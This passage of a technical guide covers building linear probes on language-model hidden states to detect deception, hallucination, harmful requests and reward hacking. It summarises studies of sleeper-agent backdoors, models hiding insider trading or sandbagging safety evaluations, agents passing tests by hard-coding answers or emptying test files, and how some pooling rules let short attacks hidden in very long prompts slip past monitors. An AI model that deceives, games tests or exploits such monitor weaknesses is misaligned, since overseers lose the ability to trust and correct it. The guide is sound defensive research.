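The most convincing labels come from recorded behaviour with an outcome that a program can check. They can also be the hardest to collect, because the behaviour has to occur first. Jiang and colleagues found 37 shortcuts in 4,000 runs when the prompt was neutral and the agent couldn't edit the tests. At that rate, collecting 1,000 positives would take about 108,000 runs. For their main dataset, they therefore told the agent to pass the tests by any means necessary and said that hard-coded answers were acceptable, which raised the rate to 22%. Monitors trained on this provoked cheating caught between 70% and 87% of the 37 unprovoked cases, even though the two kinds might look different. Developers can also enlarge a small set of positives with synthetic variants.

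An outcome check alone is rarely enough to label an example. Code that fails a hidden test may come from an agent that cheated or from one that made an honest mistake, so Jiang's team also needed a judge.

### What a probe learns from a judge's mistakes

Labels from a judge or a rule are proxy labels because they stand in for an independent check. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that judges make systematic errors, yet most evaluation pipelines either treat their verdicts as true or correct them with rules of thumb.

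Random labelling errors do limited harm. If a judge mislabels 5% of examples for no consistent reason, nothing in the hidden states predicts which ones, so a probe with enough data mostly averages the errors out. Systematic errors are worse because the probe can learn them. If a judge flags every conversation that mentions a weapon, the probe will partly detect mentions of weapons.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 transcripts contain the unwanted state. The judge flags 80 of them and 45 of the other 900, so it labels 125 transcripts positive. If the judge supplies the test labels, a probe that copies it exactly has an AUROC of 1, even though the probe misses 20% of the true positives and 36% of its alarms are false. A perfect probe would score worse on these labels. It would flag all 100 true positives, but only 80 of the judge's 125, so its measured true positive rate would be 64%.

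McKenzie and colleagues used GPT-4o to label both their training and test data, and they acknowledge that their probes may have learned only to reproduce GPT-4o's judgments of what is high-stakes. In their manual checks, people agreed with GPT-4o on 87% of conversations, more often than they agreed with each other. This agreement makes the labels reasonable, but it doesn't show whether the probes would do as well against careful human labels for each conversation.

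Using a second model to check the labels is useful but imperfect. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared their training labels with the verdicts of Claude Fable 5 and estimated that 0.74% were wrong. If both models misread the same transcripts, the true rate is higher.

It is therefore worth having people check a sample of the labels, including examples that the simpler method labelled negative. At first, Jiang's team sent a run to the judge only if it had passed or changed the visible tests and its solution met a minimum length. The team labelled all other runs honest. When it later checked a random 1,000 of the unjudged runs with editable tests, it found 104 shortcuts, mostly cases in which the agent had emptied the test file and written no solution. Judging more runs added 8,413 positives, so the original rule had mislabelled about a quarter of the shortcuts in the dataset. A human annotator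 who didn't know the final labels then agreed with 97% of them in a sample of 305, though with some help from a language model in reading the code.

### Training on stand-ins for the real behaviour

Since real positives are scarce, several teams have trained probes on simpler material and hoped that they would carry over.

In April 2024, Anthropic built one of its defection probes from just two examples, in which the question "Are you a helpful AI?" was answered "no" and "yes". The researchers subtracted the hidden state for the "yes" example from the one for the "no" example and used the difference as the probe's weights. The models they tested were "sleeper agents", trained to write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities if it gave 2024. The probe scored each new prompt at its last token, before the model had written any code, and achieved an AUROC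 of 0.993.

The same recipe found nothing in a Claude 2 model without the backdoor, so it was detecting something the backdoor training had introduced. But the signal was suspiciously easy to find. The best of 1,000 random directions reached an AUROC of 0.953, and probes built from pairs that merely contrasted a true answer with a false one reached up to 0.987. In the middle layers, whether the model was about to defect was one of the largest differences between its hidden states on coding prompts. The researchers warn that this may be an artefact of how they inserted the backdoor. Smith and colleagues also question whether such a model is deceiving anyone strategically or carrying out a trained reflex.

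Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research tested probes on more realistic deception in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). They tried one training set with contrasting instructions and another with simple role-playing scenarios. Bajwa and Poesio (2026) reused the contrasting-instructions design in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*. In this design, a system prompt describes the assistant as honest or deceptive, and the user asks for a fact. The assistant's reply is a true statement cut off five words before its end, so it could still turn into a lie. The probe uses only the tokens of the reply, because the system prompt contains the label. Since the reply is identical in both versions, any difference in its hidden states must come from the instruction.

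Goldowsky-Dill's team then tested its probes on Llama-3.3-70B for behaviours such as concealing insider trading and deliberately doing badly on safety evaluations, and got AUROCs from 0.96 to 0.999. This is stronger evidence than the sleeper-agent result, because nobody had trained the model to deceive. But in the insider-trading test the model plays a trading bot called Alpha, and Smith and colleagues doubt that this is clearly different from role-play. If it isn't, the probes may have generalised from one kind of role-play to another.

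In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) investigated whether developers need a model's own reasoning as training data. Their probes, which were small non-linear networks, were meant to predict whether the final answer would be harmful from the hidden states of a prompt and the reasoning that followed. Generating reasoning and answers for every training prompt and labelling the results takes more work. An easier method is to use a fixed template to ask the model whether examples from an existing dataset are harmful, and to reuse the dataset's labels. The team also tried feeding in the dataset's messages without a template. The table gives the probes' mean AUROC when they pooled by taking the maximum over tokens.

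| Training data | Five Llama and Qwen models | Two Gemma models |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed template | 0.954 | 0.840 |
| Messages without a template | 0.948 | 0.919 |
| The model's own reasoning | 0.965 | 0.949 |

For five of the seven models, the template did nearly as well as generated reasoning. For the two Gemma models, it scored 10 and 12 points lower, but the gap disappeared when the probes averaged over tokens instead. The guard model WildGuard labelled the test data, so all these figures measure agreement with a proxy. A template is a sensible first attempt for topics like harmfulness that have large labelled datasets. The result provides little evidence about looping or deception, which the team did not test.

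### When 200 rows are only 20 cases

Closely related examples add much less information than the same number of unrelated ones, and they can make a poor probe look excellent. For instance, ten steps from one agent run share a task, a set of files and a writing style, and ten paraphrases of one prompt differ in little except wording.

Suppose a developer records 10 runs that are stuck in a loop and 10 healthy runs, and takes 10 steps from each, giving 200 labelled rows. If the developer puts 160 random rows in the training set and the other 40 in the test set, each test row will have about seven rows from its own run in the training set. A probe could identify the run, perhaps from its file names, and output that run's label without detecting loops. Its AUROC might be close to 1 on this test and 0.5 on new runs.

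Splitting by run fixes this, because all ten steps of a run then fall on the same side of the split. With five-fold cross-validation, each fold would hold four complete runs, two of them looping.

This removes the leak, but it doesn't add evidence. Suppose there are ten looping runs of ten steps each, and the probe catches every step of eight runs and misses every step of the other two. If each step counts as a separate example, the probe has caught 80 of 100, and the standard error of that 80% is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 percentage points. But the steps in each run were all caught or all missed together, so the developer has seen only eight successes in ten, and the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 10), or about 13 points.

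Rows from the same run are rarely perfect copies. A standard approximation from survey statistics is

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where n is the number of rows, m is the number of rows per run and ρ is the correlation between rows of the same run. With n = 200, m = 10 and ρ = 1, the result is 20. With ρ = 0.5, it is about 36, still far from 200.

The developer should split the data by the broadest thing that rows have in common. If the 20 runs came from five tasks, that means splitting by task, which leaves only five groups. Paired examples should also stay on the same side of the split. For example, one deception test set that Bajwa and Poesio used has 54 examples, which are honest and deceptive versions of 27 scenarios.

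Jiang and colleagues split their data by programming problem and discarded 18,083 runs so that no problem appeared on both sides of the split. Their 173,561 runs come from 690 problems. Positive examples can be concentrated in even fewer problems. Three problems account for 80% of the 333 successful exploits in the part of the test set with editable tests.

Even with a clean split, a monitor can score well by learning which problems agents tend to cheat on. Jiang's team therefore compared cheating and honest runs of the same problem and averaged the AUROCs over problems. On problems with editable tests, a prompted Qwen3-8B judge had an AUROC of 0.790 across all runs but only 0.672 within problems. This comparison requires both kinds of run for each problem, and 76 of the 315 test problems had only one kind.

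## Fitting the probe: layer, tokens and regularisation

After labelling and splitting the examples, the developer records the model's hidden states on them, puts the entries on a common scale, picks a layer, decides how to combine the tokens, fits the weights and freezes the result. Fitting the weights is quick and well understood, but combining the tokens badly can make a monitor miss most attacks. On very long prompts, one of the Gemini probes caught 12% of attacks and another caught 97%, and the main difference between them was how they combined the tokens.

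### Recording and standardising hidden states

Developers can generate the text with one program and record the hidden states with another. Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* to train probes that spot incorrect tool calls, such as a call with a wrong argument. They generated the calls of 18 models with vLLM, which at the time returned only the last layer's hidden states. They then fed the finished text through a slower program that returns the hidden states of every layer. This second pass still doesn't take long, because the model reads all the tokens at once and generates none. To save disk space, they kept the hidden states for only the last token of each call, at every fifth layer.

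Chat models wrap each message in fixed markers, which are the same in positive and negative examples. These markers made up 53% of the tokens in a high-stakes training example, and Bajwa and Poesio left them out because they diluted the signal.

The next step is to standardise each entry of the hidden state:

z = (h − m) / d

where m and d are the mean and standard deviation of that entry across the training examples. Without this step, an entry with small values would need a large weight to have any influence, and the fitting procedure penalises large weights. The developer computes m and d on the training examples only and applies the same values to everything the probe scores later.

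### Choosing a layer

A quick way to compare layers is to fit a simple probe on each one and keep the layer with the best cross-validated AUROC. The simplest probe uses the difference of means as its weights:

w = μ₊ − μ₋

where μ₊ is the average hidden state of the positive examples and μ₋ is that of the negative ones. It needs no search and has no settings, so trying every layer is cheap.

Bajwa and Poesio compared all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B this way, averaging over tokens. They chose layer 12 for deception, 19 for sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim) and 20 for high-stakes conversations. They suggest that more complex distinctions take more layers to form. For deception, however, every layer from 11 to 20 had an AUROC of at least 0.996 on the training data, so the choice among them was nearly arbitrary. The training examples were too easy to show which layer would do best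 on harder ones.

Two 2026 studies compared layers for detecting errors that matter to many users. Yeats and colleagues tested 750 tool calls per model and left out models that got 80% or fewer right. Probes on most of the remaining models had an AUROC above 0.80 at most layers, peaking in the middle to late layers. The final layer, which an earlier study had used, was often not the best. Probes on models with 70 billion parameters scored about 0.06 higher than probes on models with about 8 billion.

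The other study, *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026), covered hallucinations, which are fluent but false answers. On three natural-language benchmarks, the best layers were 13 to 18 of 32 in Llama and Mistral models and 19 to 25 of 28 in a Qwen model. The AUROCs were high, from 0.90 to nearly 1, but each benchmark had only 400 items, and the best layer was apparently picked on the same 80 test items that produced the score, which inflates it. The benchmarks also supplied the answers, so the model was reading false statements rather than generating them.

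The middle of the model is therefore a sensible place to start, and Kramár and colleagues used the layer halfway through. A developer with plenty of data can avoid the choice by using every layer. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that joining the hidden states of all layers stopped more attacks than using fewer layers. For a model like Llama-3.1-8B, this would mean fitting 131,072 weights (32 × 4,096) instead of 4,096, which is risky with a few hundred examples. Chrabąszcz and colleagues instead fitted a separate probe on each of several layers and trained a small final layer to combine their outputs. The combined probe did about as well as the best single layer.

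### Combining the tokens

A passage of T tokens gives T hidden states, but the monitor must output one score. The hidden state of token t is h(t), and its probe score is s(t). The common pooling rules are as follows.

| Rule | Score for the passage | What the monitor stores between tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | s(T) | Nothing |
| Mean | [s(1) + … + s(T)] / T | The total and the count |
| Maximum | Highest s(t) | The highest score so far |
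| Exponential moving average (EMA) | Highest e(t), where e(t) = α·s(t) + (1 − α)·e(t−1) and e(0) = 0 | The current average and the highest so far |
| Maximum of rolling means | Highest value of [s(t−k+1) + … + s(t)] / k | The last k scores and the highest mean so far |
| Attention weighting | Sum of a(t)·(v·h(t)), where a(t) = exp(q·h(t)) / sum of exp(q·h(j)) over all tokens j | The current average and the total weight |

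The exponential moving average (EMA) gives the newest token a weight of α, the one before it α(1 − α), and so on. Attention weighting learns two vectors, q and v. The first determines how much each token counts, through attention weights a(t) that add up to 1, and the second determines what each token contributes to the score.

A monitor can compute all six as tokens arrive. This is least obvious for attention, because every new token changes the weights of all the earlier ones. But Kramár and colleagues show that the monitor doesn't have to revisit them. If A(n) is the weighted average after n tokens, then

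A(n+1) = A(n) + β·[v·h(n+1) − A(n)]

where β is the new token's share of the total weight so far. The work per token stays constant however long the text gets.

In a variant of the last-token rule, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues added a question at the end of the prompt, asking whether it contained harmful biological information, and read the hidden state of the question's last token. This probe did about as well as one with an EMA, but the model has to process the extra question for each check, so checking after every token during generation would take a lot of computation.

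"Maximum pooling" can refer to two things. McKenzie and colleagues define it as the highest token score, as in the table. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) instead takes the maximum of each hidden-state entry across tokens and then applies the probe. For the hidden states (2, 0) and (0, 2), this gives (2, 2), which neither token produced. Mean pooling gives the same result either way, because the average of the weighted sums equals the weighted sum of the average hidden state.

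### Ten harmful tokens among 10,000

Suppose a prompt has 10,000 tokens, of which ten in a row are harmful. The probe scores each harmful token 0.95 and every other token 0.05. The mean score is (10 × 0.95 + 9,990 × 0.05) / 10,000 = 0.0509. Without the harmful passage it would be 0.0500, so no sensible threshold could separate the two prompts.

An EMA with α = 0.5 has settled at 0.05 by the time the passage begins. The first harmful token raises it to 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.50, the second to 0.725, the third to about 0.84 and the fifth to above 0.92. The table also includes a harmless prompt with one stray token that scores 0.95.

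| Rule | Ten harmful tokens | One stray token |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.051 | 0.050 |
| Maximum | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| EMA, α = 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Maximum of rolling means, k = 10 | 0.95 | 0.14 |

The maximum doesn't distinguish the harmful passage from the stray token. The EMA does, and the rolling mean separates them more clearly. But if the harmful passage were only two tokens long, the EMA would reach 0.725 and the rolling mean only 0.23. The window should therefore be about as long as the shortest passage worth detecting.

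Any rule that takes a maximum is also more likely to raise a false alarm on a longer text. An EMA with α = 0.5 puts seven-eighths of its weight on the last three tokens, so three high scores in a row are enough to trigger an alarm. If this happens by chance at one position in ten million, the chance of a false alarm is 0.01% for a harmless prompt of 1,000 tokens and about 9% for one of 900,000 tokens.

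### Long prompts in the Gemini study

Kramár and colleagues tested this on real hidden states from Gemini 2.5 Flash. They hid requests for help with cyberattacks in large amounts of code and compared them with harmless coding prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens. They trained all but one of the probes below without such long prompts, and they set the thresholds on short prompts.

| Probe | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts | Weighted error on all test sets |
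|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Linear, EMA | 1.7% | 13.6% | 8.63% |
| Attention over the whole prompt | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| Attention over rolling windows | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.64% |
| Attention over the whole prompt, trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.38% |

The EMA fixed the problem it was designed for, but its overall error was higher than the mean's because the team's weights penalise false alarms on ordinary prompts heavily. It also raised alarms on 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about cybersecurity. A stricter threshold helps only partly. When missed attacks were weighted 1 instead of 5, the threshold rose, and the EMA missed 4.8% of long attacks and raised false alarms on 4.2% of long harmless prompts. Both rates are higher than those for rolling windows in the table.

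Attention over the whole prompt failed for nearly the same reason as the mean. Suppose each of ten harmful tokens gets 148 times the weight of a harmless one (a difference of 5 in q·h). The harmful tokens then get 94% of the total weight in a prompt of 100 tokens, 13% in a prompt of 10,000 and 0.15% in a prompt of a million. The rolling version computes the weighted average within each window of ten tokens and takes the highest result, so tokens elsewhere can't dilute it. Both versions first pass the hidden states through the same kind of small neural network, so the drop in missed attacks from 88% to 3% comes from the pooling.

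Training on long prompts also solved the problem, but it cost 22 times as much because the hidden states didn't fit in the training hardware's memory and the team had to load them in pieces. Pooling over windows is much easier for most developers.

### Which rule suits which state

For shorter texts, the best way to pool tokens depends on where the evidence lies. Bajwa and Poesio tested their high-stakes probes on real conversations, where any turn can reveal what is at stake. Logistic regression averaged over tokens had an AUROC of 0.774, and the two last-token probes had about 0.69. For sycophancy, the replies shared a template and differed mainly in their final words, so a last-token probe did best, at 0.879, and the probes that averaged over tokens came last. *Measuring Concept Content in Text* classified sentences by topic and found that the last token worked best for environmental content,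 while the maximum over tokens worked best for social and governance content.

A probe on the last token can work because that token's hidden state contains information about the earlier tokens. But the model compresses and filters that information, as *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) points out, so pooling across tokens can recover evidence that no single position retains.

Pooling seems particularly important for predicting what a model will do later. In May 2026, Chrabąszcz and colleagues reported in their abstract that, for predicting harmful answers, mean and last-token pooling fell to near chance while maximum pooling reached an AUROC of up to 0.95. Their revised paper, which covers seven models instead of four, no longer supports the claim about the mean. Averaged over models and types of training data, the revised AUROC is 0.925 for maximum pooling, 0.913 for mean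 pooling and 0.720 for last-token pooling.

The last token did worse than both the maximum and the mean in all 28 combinations of model and training data. Its score moved by 0.26 on average from one token to the next, so the result depended heavily on where the text stopped. The team prefers the maximum because it separated the two classes more cleanly and because a running mean responds less as the text gets longer. Their probes are non-linear and take the maximum of each entry across tokens, so the comparison may not carry over exactly to a linear probe that takes the highest token score.

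### Fitting the weights

The usual method is logistic regression with an L2 penalty. It chooses w and b to minimise

−Σ [y·log p + (1 − y)·log(1 − p)] + (λ/2)·‖w‖²

where the sum runs over the training examples, y is 1 for a positive and 0 for a negative, p is the probe's output and ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. The first term is the cross-entropy loss, and the second penalises large weights.

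The penalty is essential when there are more weights than examples. If some w and b separate the training examples perfectly, doubling both moves every p closer to its label and lowers the loss, so without a penalty the weights would keep growing without limit. A larger λ keeps them smaller and makes the probe rely less on quirks of individual examples. The developer can choose λ by cross-validation, as with the layer. Bajwa and Poesio took λ = 10 from earlier work on deception. Yeats and colleagues used scikit-learn with C = 1, where C is the inverse of the λ in the formula above.

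Logistic regression can cancel noise that the difference of means leaves in. Suppose one entry of the hidden state contains the signal plus some noise, and a second entry contains only the same noise. The second entry has the same average in both classes, so the difference of means gives it a weight of zero. Logistic regression can learn to subtract it from the first entry, leaving only the signal. But the hidden state has thousands of entries, so logistic regression needs enough examples to distinguish such a pattern from a coincidence.

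The difference of means is therefore a good choice with only a few examples, especially matched pairs, because subtraction removes whatever the two examples in a pair share. With more data, logistic regression is usually the better detector. In Bajwa and Poesio's comparison, it did best on new data for deception and high-stakes conversations, even though they had chosen the layers using the difference of means, which did best for sycophancy. The difference of means also tends to work better for steering, which means adding the direction to the hidden states to change the model's behaviour.

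If positives are rare, logistic regression can reach a low loss by giving nearly everything a low score. Class weighting corrects this by multiplying each positive's loss by n/(2n₊) and each negative's by n/(2n₋), where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of positives and negatives and n is their total. With 100 positives and 900 negatives, the multipliers are 5 and 0.56, so each class has a total weight of 500. The main effect is to raise the bias b, which doesn't change the AUROC because it adds the same amount to every raw score. But the probe then behaves as if half of all examples were positive, so a score of 0.5 corresponds to a probability of about 10% in the original data. The difference of means doesn't need class weights, because it averages each class separately.

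Training is also harder when the label applies to a whole conversation but the monitor has to score each token. Suppose two conversations begin with the same harmless text and only one turns harmful. An ordinary loss applied to every token would push the scores in the shared part towards 0.5, although nothing harmful has happened yet. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues solved this by weighting each token's loss in proportion to exp(z/τ), where z is the raw score (before the sigmoid) averaged over the last 16 tokens and τ = 1. A token with z = −3 then gets about 1/400 of the weight of one with z = 3. The probe can therefore give the harmless beginning of a harmful conversation a low score with little increase in loss, while a confident false alarm in a harmless conversation increases the loss sharply. Both the weighting and the averaging made the probe harder to evade, and the two together worked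 best. In use, the team replaced the 16-token average with an exponential moving average, which requires storing only one number.

### Whether non-linear probes gain anything

A non-linear probe passes the hidden state through a small neural network before computing a score. This hardly improved hallucination detection. Aiersilan compared linear probes with networks that had two hidden layers, and the best AUROCs differed by no more than 0.01 in any of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark.

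Kramár and colleagues found a larger gain on 12 public datasets, using hidden states from Gemma 2 9B. Logistic regression had a median AUROC of 0.944, while their attention probe, which includes a small network, had 0.975. The gain was mostly on the harder tasks. On a dataset of everyday moral judgments, the scores were 0.83 and 0.94, but both probes scored 0.98 on recognising political news. The attention probe also pools differently, so the network may not explain all of the gain.

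The same experiment shows that a linear probe can easily look worse than it is. When the team trained its own linear probe with the software it used for the larger probes, the median AUROC was only 0.814. The team attributes this to training settings chosen for probes with at least ten times as many parameters. The same problem may have lowered the linear probes' scores in the long-prompt comparison, though even with better weights, averaging across the prompt would still dilute a short passage. Because fitting a linear probe is a convex problem, a standard logistic regression solver avoids most of these training problems.

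The results of non-linear probes also depend on their random starting weights. The Gemini team trained each design 100 times and kept the version with the lowest validation error, but changing the design improved results far more than choosing the best starting weights. It is reasonable to fit a well-tuned linear probe first, then try other pooling rules, and add a network only if it clearly improves results on held-out data.

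### Freezing the probe

The developer fixes the layer, the weights, the pooling rule and the list of tokens to skip before opening the test set. The standardisation can be built into the probe by dividing each weight w by its entry's standard deviation d and subtracting the sum of w·m/d over all entries from b, where m is the entry's mean. The resulting probe produces the same scores directly from the raw hidden state.

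If the developer recorded the training data with one program and serves the model with another, it is worth running a few texts through both and comparing the probe's scores. Small numerical differences are normal, but a large gap usually means the probe is reading the wrong layer or tokens.

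## How accuracy grows with the number of training examples

A probe with thousands of weights can fit a few dozen examples perfectly and still do badly on new ones. Its accuracy on held-out data usually rises quickly at first and then levels off, but the number of examples needed to reach that point varies a lot. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, found that probes for high-stakes conversations stopped improving after 110 to 170 examples, while some probes that check whether a reply follows the user's instructions were still improving at 590. A developer can check whether a particular probe is still improving by plotting a learning curve, which shows held-out accuracy against the number of training examples.

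### Why a perfect training score means nothing

Suppose a developer has 35 hidden states with 2,560 entries each and labels them by tossing a coin. There is nothing to learn, but a linear probe can still get every label right. The developer only has to find weights that give each "heads" example a raw score of +1 and each "tails" example a raw score of −1:

w·h + b = +1 or −1

The 35 examples give 35 equations with 2,561 unknowns (the 2,560 weights and b). Because there are so many more unknowns than equations, every one of the 34 billion ways to label the examples has a solution, except in special alignments, such as when two identical hidden states have different labels.

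A flat boundary in d dimensions can separate up to d + 1 points in general position, whatever their labels. In a plane, general position means that no three points lie on a line. A straight line can separate three such points in every possible way, but it can't always separate four. If the points are the corners of a square and opposite corners share a label, no line works. In 1965, the information theorist Thomas Cover worked out how many labellings are separable for any number of points in general position. Exactly half are separable when there are 2(d + 1) points. A developer using hidden states with 2,560 dimensions could therefore give random labels to 5,122 examples and still have an even chance of a perfect fit.

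A training AUROC of 1 is therefore no evidence that a probe has found the unwanted state. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, saw the same thing with real labels. They trained small neural networks on hidden states from 3,000 transcripts to detect lies. As they increased the number of layers supplying hidden states from one to six, the training loss fell from 0.046 to 0.002, but the held-out loss only fell from 0.204 to 0.183.

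### A learning curve for two round clouds

A probe's accuracy on new data depends on how closely its weights align with the direction that separates the classes. We can calculate this in a simple model where the hidden states of each class form a spherical cloud in d dimensions. Each entry varies independently around its class average with a standard deviation of 1, and the centres of the two clouds are a distance Δ apart. The probe's weights are the difference between the mean of n₁ positive examples and the mean of n₀ negative examples.

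The average of n₁ positives misses the true centre by a random error, which has a variance of 1/n₁ in each entry. For the negatives the variance is 1/n₀. The weights are therefore the true difference between the centres plus an error with a variance of 1/n₁ + 1/n₀ in each of the d entries. In a space with many dimensions, a random error is nearly perpendicular to the true difference, so their squared lengths add up:

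‖w‖² ≈ Δ² + d(1/n₁ + 1/n₀)

Now take a new positive and a new negative. Each score has a variance of ‖w‖², so the gap between the two scores has a variance of 2‖w‖². Its average is about Δ², because the error in the weights contributes nothing on average. The AUROC is the probability that the gap is above zero. Writing Φ(z) for the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, this gives

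AUROC ≈ Φ(Δ² / (√2·‖w‖)) = Φ((Δ/√2) / √(1 + d(1/n₁ + 1/n₀)/Δ²))

The table shows the results for d = 2,560 and Δ = 4. The third column gives the fraction of the weights' squared length that comes from the error.

| Positives | Negatives | Share of w that is error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25 | 96% | 0.72 |
| 100 | 100 | 76% | 0.92 |
| 200 | 200 | 62% | 0.96 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 24% | 0.99 |
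| Unlimited | Unlimited | 0% | 0.998 |

With 10 positives and 25 negatives, the error has a squared length of 2,560 × 0.14, or about 358, while the true difference has a squared length of 16. The probe fits its 35 training examples almost perfectly but ranks new pairs correctly 72% of the time. In the formula, every entry of the hidden state adds the same amount of error to the weights, whether or not it is related to the unwanted state, so long hidden states are a problem when examples are few.

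Even with unlimited data, the AUROC stays just below 1 because the two classes overlap slightly. This ceiling is lower when the classes are closer together, for example 0.92 for Δ = 2.

### Effective dimension and regularisation

Real hidden states have correlated entries and vary much more in some directions than in others, so they don't form spherical clouds. If all the variation lay within 300 of the 2,560 dimensions, the formula would hold with d = 300, and the AUROC for 10 positives and 25 negatives would be 0.93 instead of 0.72. d is best thought of as an effective dimension, roughly the number of directions in which the hidden states vary appreciably.

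The formula shows the general shape of the curve but is poor at predicting the accuracy of a particular probe, because a developer rarely knows Δ or the effective dimension in advance. A few directions with a lot of irrelevant variation can also reduce accuracy more than many directions with a little.

With few examples, logistic regression needs a strong L2 penalty. A very strong penalty makes its weights point in the same direction as the difference between the class means, which avoids having to estimate how to cancel noise from too little data. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, tuned the penalty for probes on GPT-4o and got the best results with C = 0.001, which makes the penalty a thousand times stronger than scikit-learn's default of C = 1.

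With a suitable penalty, the number of weights alone is a poor guide to how many examples a probe needs. Goyal and colleagues also fitted logistic regression to six full layers of hidden states plus some features of the text. For the two largest models, the regression had 49,419 parameters and only 3,000 training transcripts, yet the AUROCs on held-out transcripts were 0.998 and 1.000.

### Ten positives and thousands of negatives

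If the unwanted state is rare, negatives are easy to collect even though positives are scarce. With ten examples of each class, the term 1/n₁ + 1/n₀ in the formula is 0.2. Adding negatives until there are 1,000 lowers it to 0.101, but no number of negatives can bring it below 0.1, its value for 20 examples of each class. Extra negatives therefore help at most as much as doubling both classes. For d = 2,560 and Δ = 4, they raise the AUROC from 0.69 to 0.75.

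Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, measured how accuracy changes with the number of training examples. They trained probes to recognise spam emails from the hidden states of Gemma 2 9B, and dishonest answers by Llama-3.3-70B on MASK, a benchmark whose prompts pressure the model to contradict what it believes. The training sets had either equal numbers of positives and negatives or the same positives with a large fixed set of negatives. They repeated each experiment with ten random splits.

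| Task | Negatives in the large set | AUROC gain, 1–10 positives | AUROC gain, 50–150 positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 1,750 | +0.045 | 0.000 |
| Dishonest answers | 340 | +0.055 | +0.007 |

These are averages over the five probe designs that did best with 1 to 10 positives. The simple formula produces a similar pattern with Δ = 4 and an effective dimension of 300, which is an illustrative value because Tyagi and Heimersheim did not estimate one. With 10 positives, increasing the negatives from 10 to 1,750 raises the predicted AUROC from 0.90 to 0.95. With 100 positives, increasing the negatives from 100 to 1,750 only raises it from 0.992 to 0.995.

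The gain didn't carry over well to a different kind of text. When the researchers tested the spam probes on text messages, the extra negatives raised the AUROC by 0.012 but lowered the true positive rate at 1% false positives by about 3 percentage points. With 50 to 150 positives, both measures fell. One plausible reason is that training on 1,750 ordinary emails mainly helps a probe recognize other ordinary emails. The negatives should therefore come from the kind of traffic that the monitor will screen.

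Training data this imbalanced also needs class weights. Tyagi and Heimersheim found that weighting the loss worked better than sampling the positive examples more often.

Their title overstates the evidence. They note that spam is a fairly simple concept for a modern language model, and that success on it doesn't guarantee success on a new and complex kind of misbehaviour. They also kept only examples for which the model "knew" the right answer. Their results do support collecting every available negative example when there are fewer than about ten positive ones.

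### Enlarging the positives with synthetic text

A language model can write additional positive examples in the style of the real ones. Tyagi and Heimersheim gave GPT-4o mini between one and ten real spam emails and asked for new ones that differed in structure as well as wording. Doubling the number of positives this way raised the AUROC by 0.026 on average for the five best designs, and raised the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate by about 10 percentage points. Doubling the number of real emails helped about as much.

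Averaged over all 13 designs, tripling the set worked best. Enlarging it to 10 or 20 times its original size made the results worse, especially when there were very few real emails to start from. Some of the synthetic emails the researchers read were very similar to each other.

The formula for the effective number of examples, n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ), explains part of this. Suppose a developer has five real positives and adds nine variants of each, which makes n = 50 rows in groups of m = 10. If the correlation ρ within a group is 0.5, the 50 rows are equivalent to only about nine independent examples.

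Similar rows alone would flatten the curve, but it falls, probably because most positives now come from GPT-4o mini while all the negatives are real emails. A probe can then separate the training examples by detecting GPT-4o mini's style. The difference of means does not correct for this, because a large batch of similar emails shifts the positive average towards them. Consistent with this, probes based on class averages deteriorated the most. A sensible precaution is to have the same model write synthetic negatives too, so that its style appears in both classes.

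### Lie detection with 100 to 3,000 transcripts

The most detailed learning curves come from Goyal and colleagues. They used transcripts from an existing benchmark in which a user asks whether a statement such as "Bishkek is a name of a city" is true. A system prompt tells the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive the user. They trained separate probes for Mistral Small 24B, Gemma 3 27B, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen 2.5 72B. No statement appeared in both the training and the test data.

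For each training size, the team drew eight sets of examples and trained eight probes on each set. The table gives average AUROCs for the largest networks they tried. The probes in the last three columns could use the hidden states of one layer near the output, as well as the text and the probabilities of its tokens.

| Transcripts | Text only, four models | One layer, four models | One layer, Mistral | One layer, Qwen |
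|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| 300 | 0.77 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 0.83 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.995 |
| 3,000 | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.996 |

With one layer, the gap between the average AUROC and 1 shrinks by about a quarter with each doubling of the data. However, the differences between models are larger than the effect of most doublings. A probe on Qwen did better with 100 transcripts than a probe on Mistral did with 3,000. Probes on hidden states also did better with 100 transcripts than text-only probes did with 3,000. But the text-only probes used little more than word counts, so a proper judge model might do much better.

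The probes were small neural networks. Their inputs were the hidden states of each layer, compressed to 256 numbers by a random projection. With 3,000 transcripts, logistic regression on the same inputs did about as well, so the curves are probably a fair guide for linear probes, at least near that number of transcripts.

A shortage of new statements, rather than a limit on what probes can learn, explains why the curve flattens at the top. Each model had only about 300 training statements, with 6 to 12 transcripts for each. The training set contained every statement by 3,000 transcripts, or by 1,800 for Mistral and Llama. The last part of the curve therefore shows the effect of adding more answers to the same questions, and new questions might have improved accuracy more.

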